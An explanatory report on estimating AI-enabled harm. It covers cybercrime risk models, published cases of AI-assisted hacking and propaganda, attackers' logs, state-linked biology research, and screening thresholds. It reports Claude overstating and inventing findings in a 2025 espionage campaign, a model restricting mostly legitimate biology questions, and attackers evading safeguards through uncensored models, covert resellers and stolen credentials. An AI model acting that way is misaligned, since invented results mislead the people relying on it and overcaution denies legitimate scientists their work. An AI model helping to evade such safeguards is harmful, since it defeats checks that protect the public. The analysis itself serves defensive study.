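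Victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024, so an estimate of $102 million for one narrow type of attack is plausible, while $10 billion would have suggested a mistake. But the records need interpretation. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculate that this would mean about 160,000 a year for each criminal, and they suspect that such counts include every phishing email or automated scan.

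*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides an assumed total of $500 billion in annual cybercrime losses among ten types of attack. It attributes $55 billion to ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, based on 500,000 attempts a year, a 20% success rate and $550,000 of damage per success. That means 100,000 successful attacks a year, but a count cited by Murray and colleagues, of about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, suggests only about 10,000 a year against organizations of all sizes. Unreported attacks could explain some of the gap. Matching the $500 billion total does not confirm the individual numbers, since many other combinations would produce the same total. The paper describes its values as illustrative.

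Estimating the effect of AI is harder, because no records link a benchmark score to a number of crimes. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about the small-company ransomware model. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. On the one model that both assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in harm than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, though this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

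In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It reduced expected harm from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these reductions partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which allowed for the possibility that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and had narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

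Later records of ransomware payments and attacks will give some indication of whether these models were close. Righetti's model will take far longer to test. If the annual risk is 1.05%, there is a 90% chance of ten years without such an epidemic. If it is 0.15%, the chance is 98.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

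### The dispute over putting numbers on terrorism

Experts were arguing about whether to quantify terrorism risk long before AI became a concern. Righetti cites works on this question, including a 2008 National Academies report on the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment. One objection is that the methods come from engineering, where failures, such as a pump breaking, are not deliberate. Terrorists adapt, so a fixed probability for each method of attack may be wrong as soon as defenders act on it.

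For criminals who want money, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expresses the choice as a formula:

expected profit = chance of success × value of the target − cost of the attack

A criminal who would have to spend $6,000 attacking a company for a 5% chance of gaining $100,000 would lose $1,000 on average and has no reason to try. If AI halves the cost, the same attack earns $2,000 on average, and attempts may go from none to many. If the company then improves its defenses and cuts the chance of success to 2%, the attack loses $1,000 on average again. An attempt rate taken from past data would not have predicted either change.

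Murray and colleagues leave new defenses out of their cybercrime models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Righetti partly accounts for adaptation by doubling the attempt rate when success becomes more likely, but the factor of two is a judgment. He suggests that later models formally link the attempt rate to the probability of success.

Another objection is that a figure like 1.05% looks like a measurement even when it comes mostly from guesses. Righetti acknowledges that experts can reach vastly different conclusions with similar models, and gives the example of Matthew Bunn and John Mueller on nuclear terrorism. The 90% ranges help, but people quoting the median can easily leave them out.

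Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. The apparent errors in Righetti's report support this argument, because a reader can find the mislabeled row and the assassination rate, correct them, and see how much the answer changes. A reader couldn't do that if the report had only called the risk "significant".

Another reply is that any decision about a safeguard implies an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, so an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would do about $22 trillion of harm. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and remove all of the risk that AI adds. A company that judged only by expected harm and declined to pay for it would be acting as if the added risk were below about 0.005 percentage points a year. Righetti's range for the added risk is 0.1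 to 10 percentage points, so the safeguard would be worth its cost even at the bottom of that range.

If the safeguard cost $100 billion a year instead, it would be worth it only if the added risk exceeded about 0.46 percentage points. Righetti's medians imply 0.9 and the reviewers' imply 0.5, but both ranges extend well below the threshold. The choice would then depend on guesses about intent that the model cannot improve.

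## What is known about misuse in the wild

People already use AI models for hacking, fraud and covert propaganda, so analysts can observe some of this misuse rather than guess at it. Their evidence comes from AI developers' account records, security firms' investigations, traces that attackers leave, and reports from victims and police.

### Who can see what

Developers can read what people ask their models to do, so they sometimes learn of a plan before anyone carries it out, and sometimes learn its purpose as well. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that Russian operatives used to write updates for their bosses. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that these updates gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

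A developer can observe only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the company loses sight of a propaganda operation once it goes live. It also describes attackers who used stolen credentials, which made their activity appear to come from an innocent customer.

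Security firms investigate computer break-ins for the victims. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's Mandiant, is based on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Investigators can often establish how an intruder got in and what they took, but are much less likely to learn whether the intruder used a chatbot during the break-in.

Attackers also leave code behind, and its style can suggest that a model wrote it. Jia, of the security company ReliaQuest, describes malicious tools with repetitive explanatory comments and generic variable names as "consistent with AI-assisted generation". This is fair evidence that someone used AI but poor evidence that AI made a difference, because many programmers now let AI write their code, and a criminal may do the same just to save time. Logs of attackers' conversations with a model are far more informative, but investigators get them only when attackers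 carelessly leave them behind.

Victims know best what they lost, and in some frauds they see the AI output directly. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI imitations of colleagues. A company whose customer records disappear sees no such output, so it may not know whether AI was used. Police can search a suspect's computer for evidence of AI use, but only after they identify a suspect.

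Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence, because developers have no record of what people ask a downloaded model. Victims and security firms may notice an attack without learning which model, if any, the attacker used. If cautious attackers prefer downloaded models, developers' records will mostly cover careless attackers. A fall in misuse on a commercial service could then mean that attackers had moved elsewhere.

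### The published cases

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an online dataset of cyberattacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It listed 289 cases by 17 November 2026, including both break-ins and frauds like the one at Arup.

| Year | Published cases | Cases in which AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
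| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

In the other 197 cases, AI assisted a person, for example by writing a message or imitating a voice. The dataset classes 25 of the 92 cases in the right-hand column as attacks that AI ran on its own and 67 as semi-autonomous.

The dataset also grades the evidence that attackers used AI. It lists 146 cases as confirmed, meaning that the model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as account records or recovered conversations. Another 110 are strong, meaning that a credible firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are suspected, often on the word of the attacker or a single secondhand source. A confirmed grade does not mean that the attack would have failed without AI, or even that it succeeded.

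The totals are tiny compared with the number of cyberattacks. The dataset has 80 cases of all kinds for 2025, while Murray and colleagues, in their work on cybercrime models, cited a count of about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of that year alone. The small totals don't show that AI use is rare, because hardly anyone investigates whether an ordinary attacker used it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That is almost three times the number of cases in the dataset since 2023, although a single case can involve several accounts.

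The yearly totals may have risen partly because more companies now look for AI use and publish what they find. This is a weaker explanation for the change in what AI does, because investigators were already looking in 2024 and reported no case in which AI did the attack work itself. They may have become more eager to publish such cases since then, but several companies with separate evidence have described the same shift.

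### From espionage in 2025 to unattended attacks in 2026

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

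People still chose the targets and decided what to steal. They also had to check the work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on criminals' zero-day attack code. Its analysts had high confidence that the criminals had used AI, which they inferred from the code's textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. The group had no record of the criminals asking a model for the code, and does not believe they used Google's own model, Gemini.

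Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main hacking cases involve very different people:

| Actor, as Anthropic describes it | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Stole drone technology and, from a North African government body, over 300,000 identity records |
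| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data on about 200 client organizations from another company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organizations. Took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties. Published a search tool for looking up people linked to a political movement |
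| Russian-speaking extortionist | Stole 26 gigabytes from one victim. Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

In most of these operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated attacks, sometimes for days with little supervision. But Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber work. But the report would not include attackers who got past those safeguards undetected, so the absence of cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

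On 16 November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that looked for flaws in widely used software, wrote code to exploit them and launched the attacks without human approval. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. The system combined commercial models with models running on the attackers' own machines, so a commercial developer could have seen only part of the operation.

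Google used comments in the code to identify the attackers as Russian speakers, but it did not name a group or a government. Someone could have copied that code or planted the comments. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) says that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both, which is more cautious than Otto's headline.

Google also pointed to an August campaign in which attackers used language models against hundreds of organizations that run PaperCut, a print-management program. In September, according to SecurityBrief Asia, Google still described the shift toward AI in attacks as gradual. By November, one of its senior analysts, Kelli Vanderlee, called it a "critical inflection point for defenders".

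Automation also produces many attack programs that do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Counting them would have greatly overstated the number of people able to attack.

### What attackers' own logs show

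Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected many conversation logs that coding assistants had saved on attackers' machines. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, sorts the activity in these logs into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for flaws in other people's software.

Attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Novices made malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they could not improve them. Skilled attackers got sophisticated results from the same kinds of tools. Safeguards stopped few people in either group. When a model resisted one attacker's request, he switched to an uncensored version that did the task. Another operator got the tool he wanted before the model objected to his plans.

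This seems to contradict Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that intent, more than skill, now separates criminals from state spies. If that were right, the number of attacks would depend almost entirely on how many people want to attack. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and attackers who achieve something notable are likely to be skilled, whereas Talos's logs include people who failed. One of the Chinese undergraduates in Anthropic's cases had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and the French-speaking activist built their own tools.

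Both sets of evidence fit the narrower claim that AI lets one capable person do work that used to need a team. That would be a serious change even if novices gained little, since the world has far more competent programmers than professional hacking teams. Talos's sample has its own bias, though, because the most careful attackers leave no logs. The logs also come from cloud-based tools, so they offer little evidence about people who use only downloaded models.

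In Talos's logs, many of the people searching for software flaws were doing so for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. This work can be legal, but the same person may do both legal and illegal work. In Anthropic's report, one attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

### Interest, attempt, operational use and added harm

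Headlines about criminals "using AI" can refer to very different degrees of involvement. Four levels are worth separating:

| Level | What the evidence has to show | Example from hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Someone explored a harmful use of a model | Groups linked to China and North Korea pursued AI as a way to find software flaws |
| Attempt | Someone took concrete steps toward the harm with a model's help | Criminals prepared the zero-day attack that Google may have stopped |
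| Operational use | A model played a part in an operation that reached real targets | Claude did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign |
| Added harm | The victims are worse off than they would have been without the model | Seldom established |

Account records are good evidence of interest in misuse and of attempts at it. Establishing operational use usually requires evidence from outside the developer's service, such as a victim's logs. Estimating the added harm requires knowing what the attackers would have done without AI, which no record contains.

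In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that people running influence operations, which are covert efforts to shape public opinion, had asked Gemini for articles and other material. The group had not found the results in circulation, and it reported that none of these attempts had given a campaign a breakthrough capability. The report is evidence of interest in misuse, and perhaps of attempts, but of nothing further.

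Where propaganda does circulate, Anthropic and OpenAI measure its spread on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The companies' 2026 reports include these four operations:

| Operation | Output | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on some 70 sites | Category Two; little sign of real readers |
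| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content, plus posts and forged documents | Category Four; broadcast on FM radio and carried by local news outlets |
| Russian front organization in Latin America, the "Social Research Center" | Research by local staff, and fake leaked documents | Category Five, OpenAI's first case at that level |
| Iranian network of seven fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles, and social media comments | About a dozen outlets ran the articles; the AI-written comments drew little attention |

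The French agency ran by far the largest of the four campaigns by volume. It used Claude to write articles and to slant real news stories for different audiences, apparently for paying clients, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the results. Anthropic found little evidence that real people were reading any of it, so the case counts as operational use with no demonstrated harm. However, Anthropic stopped the operation early, and an audience might have come later.

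The Central African operation had a real audience, but AI did not create that audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had founded and funded the radio station in 2017. Claude wrote scripts, employment contracts, and a staff scoring system for the station, which may have made it cheaper to run or improved its propaganda. Measuring how much harm AI added would require knowing what the station would have broadcast without it.

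The link between AI use and reach is even weaker in the Latin American case, which had the highest rating. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a supposed research organization that Russian operatives ran through an invented persona. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the organization published was original work by employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

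The operatives told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had a reason to exaggerate. Some outside evidence supports their account, since a few of the stories spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian articles also reached real outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the network posted more after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026, so a rise in its output may have been due more to the war than to better AI.

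### How publication distorts the record

Analysts outside the companies mostly have to work from cases that someone chose to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Criminals who use a chatbot to correct the spelling in fraudulent emails will not appear, however many there are. AI did the attack work in 45% of published cases in 2026, but the share among all attacks involving AI is therefore probably much lower.

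Databases that collect other people's reports have the same problem. MIT, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, cautions that people submit them voluntarily and that the entries vary in quality and detail. Totals also depend on what counts as one case. *AI Hacking Incidents* counts each operation separately, so a single disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft in February 2024, which named five state-linked groups, accounts for five of that year's 27 cases.

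Publishers also have commercial interests. Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) on the same day as its November report, presenting the findings alongside a Google product for defending against such attacks. Anthropic's 2025 espionage report likewise recommends that security teams try AI for defense.

Anthropic's list of misuse also includes distillation, or training a rival model on Claude's answers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that the company accuses seven Chinese laboratories of it. Those laboratories compete with Anthropic, and part of the harm is to its own business. US security agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of something similar earlier that week, which gives the charge some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on information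 from companies like Anthropic. Anthropic's report also covers biological misuse, where the main difficulty is judging what the users intended.

Commercial interest can also discourage disclosure, since it is embarrassing for a company to announce that spies used its product. The embarrassment is smaller when the company can add that it stopped them, as Anthropic does for every operation in its September report. Developers' reports also necessarily leave out any operations they never noticed.

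Lack of corroboration is a more serious weakness. Only 57 of the 289 cases in *AI Hacking Incidents*, about one in five, were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. The dataset names the model in 119 cases.

A long list of news stories can hide their reliance on a single source. For the 2025 espionage campaign, the AI Incident Database lists articles from the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and many smaller outlets, but they all followed Anthropic's disclosure. Grabo called this kind of repetition false confirmation. Some journalists did question the interpretation. According to one headline in the list, the supposedly autonomous campaign "still required a ton of human work". Anthropic's own figures are consistent with that reading, because the 10 to 20% of the effort left to humans included choosing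 targets and checking false results, which may take more skill than that share suggests.

Other cases have better support. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries, tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was behind it. Microsoft published its own account of part of the Russian espionage operation in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. An analyst can give these cases more weight than a case that a single company inferred from the style of some code.

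### How much harm AI has added

Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, which it defines as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have caused without it, by looking for differences in speed, scale and depth. Its evidence includes a break-in that went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. It also judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

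Experienced investigators are probably right that AI made the attackers faster, but whether the victims lost more as a result may differ from case to case. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before AI agents could help, so its affiliates would probably have stolen from someone anyway. The lone activist is a stronger example of added harm, because one person is unlikely to have broken into 14 organizations and built a search tool for tens of millions of records in a few months without help. Even in that case, investigators have to imagine what the attacker would have done without AI, because they have no comparison group working without it, as the Active Site trial did.

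The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also cautions that it is hard to establish how far AI is responsible for changes in real-world attacks. Attackers were improving before they had AI models, and the number of attacks also depends on how many targets are poorly defended. After investigating 2025 breaches, Mandiant acknowledged that attackers were adopting AI but stressed the human and systemic failures that let them in.

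Totals for a whole type of attack avoid some of these difficulties because they don't depend on anyone's judgment about a particular attacker. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. The true odds are less extreme, because August was quoted partly for having the highest count and because one group can exploit several flaws. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the doubling.

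AI is a plausible cause of the increase, since the newest models are good at finding such flaws and several of the attackers in these reports used them to do so. But defenders have the same models, and may be catching attacks that they would have missed in 2025. The count also includes every exploited zero-day, whether a person or a model found it. To attribute the increase to AI, Google would need to know how many of the 22 flaws attackers found with a model's help, and how many of those they would have found without it.

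## Judging intent from how a model is used

An AI developer that finds a worrying request usually has to guess why the user made it. In hacking cases the purpose is often clear, because few people have an innocent reason to copy a stranger's customer database. Intent is harder to judge in biology, where a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may ask the same question.

Besides the hacking cases, Anthropic's September 2026 report covers five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

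### Five cases from Anthropic

| Subject | What raised concern | What fits ordinary science |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | The work could make the virus more harmful, and a military institute was to host it | The applicants appeared to be civilians, and the work could help with vaccines |
| Bird flu | The research concerned how the virus adapts to mammals, and the user hid their identity | The user had a credible institution, and the work could help to spot dangerous natural strains |
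| Poxviruses | A state-associated laboratory planned work with live viruses, and the user reached Claude through a covert reseller | The grant application aimed to weaken the virus |
| Animal venoms | Some of the compounds could paralyze, and a state program supported the work | The stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants |
| Toxins | The user told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | The user presented most of the work as medical |

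Much of the concealment in these cases has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and the people in these cases got around the controls that enforce this. Anyone in those countries who wants to use Claude has to do the same, even a chemist who only wants a paper translated, so a hidden location does little to distinguish a weapons scientist from any other scientist there. The request for vague progress reports is better evidence, because scientists normally want their funders to know what they are studying, although secrecy rules or an unpublished discovery could also explain it.

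The military institute is also ambiguous. Armies study infectious diseases to protect their own soldiers, and the US Army has an institute for this. But a weapons program might well use such an institute, so the affiliation was a good reason to look further. Anthropic investigated even though its filter had blocked every exchange connected with the application, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

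The models' contribution varied. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the poxvirus case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, and the filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

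Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity it associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the same work could serve good or harmful ends. Anthropic does not say how many were in each group. It concludes that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls to use Claude for dual-use work, often knowing that the work is dual-use. It does not conclude that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

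### How the press described the same cases

Some news coverage was more definite than Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not say. In the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote of "several potential plots". A plot is a plan to do harm, but he also explained that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

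McPhillips was more careful in CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reporting that the researchers' intentions were uncertain. But she described all 35 research efforts as potentially concerning and didn't mention that most were ordinary science. Anthropic makes this mistake easy by introducing the search right after mentioning "potentially concerning activity".

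Combs quotes a social media user in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims. That is largely true of the biology cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries because identifying people who may be innocent could expose them to harm. This is a good reason, but withholding the names leaves outsiders dependent on Anthropic's judgment.

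Two outside experts reviewed the report before publication, and both drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, told Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

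Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons. If he is right, a virologist at a military institute in one of those countries is more likely than most virologists to be contributing to a weapons program. But this is true of every virologist at those institutes, so it can't be used to tell which of them, if any, are doing so.

### Why requests reveal so little

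Judging intent is difficult mainly because harmful and beneficial research overlap. Knowing how bird flu adapts to mammals helps health agencies recognize a dangerous strain in nature, and could help someone make one. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. When a user asks about either subject, the only information available to a filter is the subject itself and whatever purpose the user chooses to give.

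Capable people also have a reason to claim an innocent purpose. Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of low sophistication. A filter that looks for stated malice may therefore catch mostly the people least able to make a weapon. A developer who tests the filter with crude requests will overestimate how many skilled attackers it would stop.

An honest researcher can be working on a weapon without knowing it. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons program, thought they were doing basic or defensive research because their superiors had not told them the program's overall goal. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

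If those scientists had used a chatbot, even a perfect lie detector would have cleared many of them, because they could have answered every question about their purpose truthfully. It was the people who ran Biopreparat who intended to make weapons, so evidence about its leaders and funders would have been more useful than the scientists' conversations.

### The arithmetic of screening

Even a very good filter would flag mostly innocent users if malicious users were rare. Suppose that 10 of a model's 10 million users are planning serious harm, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged user is malicious would be about 1 in 1,100.

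If a system flags 90% of malicious users and 0.1% of innocent ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900. It turns prior odds of malice of about 1 to 1,000,000 into 900 to 1,000,000. The flag is strong evidence, but malicious users are so rare that a flagged person is still almost certainly innocent.

Now suppose there is a second signal that 90% of malicious users show and 0.9% of innocent ones do, a likelihood ratio of 100. If it is independent of the filter, the chance for a user with both signals rises to about 8%. A third such signal would raise it to 90%:

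| Users remaining | Malicious | Innocent | Chance that one of them is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Also showing a second signal | 8.1 | 90 | 8% |
| Also showing a third signal | 7.3 | 0.8 | 90% |

This works only if the signals are independent. If the second signal comes from another program that reads the same conversations, a thriller writer who sets off one program will probably set off the other. If 30% of the innocent people the filter flagged also set off the second program, about 3,000 of them remain instead of 90, and the chance is only 0.27%. Repetition adds little, as with Curveball's story about Iraq. A useful second signal has to come from somewhere else, such as a person's employer, purchases or history with the police.

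A 0.09% chance is enough to justify some responses. At 15 minutes per flagged account, a trained reviewer would need 2,500 hours to check 10,000 accounts, a little more than a year's work. A large company can easily afford that. Sending police to 10,000 homes to find nine people would be much harder to defend.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, and the company banned the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

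O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. After the system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning". Cheng and Jones of Reuters quote OpenAI as saying that a referral had to meet a higher threshold than a ban.

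Much more came out in December 2026 in the Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026), which is based on an analysis of the shooter's chats. According to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, she had more than 28,000 exchanges with ChatGPT from August 2023 on, through two accounts. She imagined mass shootings in at least 39 conversations. ChatGPT tried to dissuade her in more than 2,000 messages.

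About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some wanted to. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they thought the material was fantasy and partly to protect the user's privacy. Two days after the ban, she was using another account. OpenAI connected the two accounts only after the shooting.

The company's reviewers also lacked information that the police had. Israel National News reported that police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Violent chats and such visits are each weak evidence of a coming massacre, because many people write violent fiction and many families call the police in a crisis. Together they are much stronger evidence, but only the police could have combined them, and only if OpenAI had first reported the chats.

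Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, claims that one call "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), but no court has tested that claim. The police already knew the shooter was troubled, and a report of violent chats might not have changed what they did. But it might have led to another visit or a check on whether she still had access to guns.

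### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but allows that a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria.

That is only partly reassuring, because any company can write criteria that catch a case it already knows about. A better test is how many harmless people the company would report to the police under the same criteria. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, a review that could show how many. OpenAI had not specifically confirmed that it would do so when BetaKit published *OpenAI sets new safety standards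 following Solomon meeting*.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Two hundred in three months is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so either reviewers must be dismissing nearly everything the filters flag, or the filters must be flagging very little. Without knowing how many flags there were and what the police found, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

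OpenAI reports far more cases of suspected child exploitation than of planned violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child exploitation reports for the first half of 2026. Reviewers of those cases mostly have to recognize illegal material, but to refer someone for planning violence, they have to predict what that person will do.

A low threshold for reporting users to the police can also harm people. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) warns that it could expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He adds that the same duty to report would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would instead require companies to publish their criteria and yearly totals. OpenAI has also said that officers who turn up unannounced can distress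 a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company.

Geist's proposal would make it possible to judge a threshold, but someone would still have to choose one. The choice is easier if there are responses milder than a ban or a call to the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can now end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Wrongly ending a conversation or pausing an account does little harm, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence. But pausing one account would not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter from using her second one.

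The lawsuits could also discourage companies from screening conversations. A Korean lawyer, 정 (2026), observes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that a company that screens them may bear more legal responsibility than one that never checks. If courts rule that way, some developers may screen less, which would leave less evidence about every kind of misuse.

### Checking the user instead of the request

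Anthropic, by contrast, concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, which rely on information about the account and the institution behind it. Its filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and by design it let through most of the venom and toxin research. A stricter filter would also have blocked medical research. Weber also wants to restrict models with such capabilities to trusted researchers.

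Biologists have good reason to object to the alternative of broad filtering for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions, most of which come from legitimate scientists. Scientists refused by one model may use another. The operator of the covert platform saw academic researchers as customers who disliked being blocked, and changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models.

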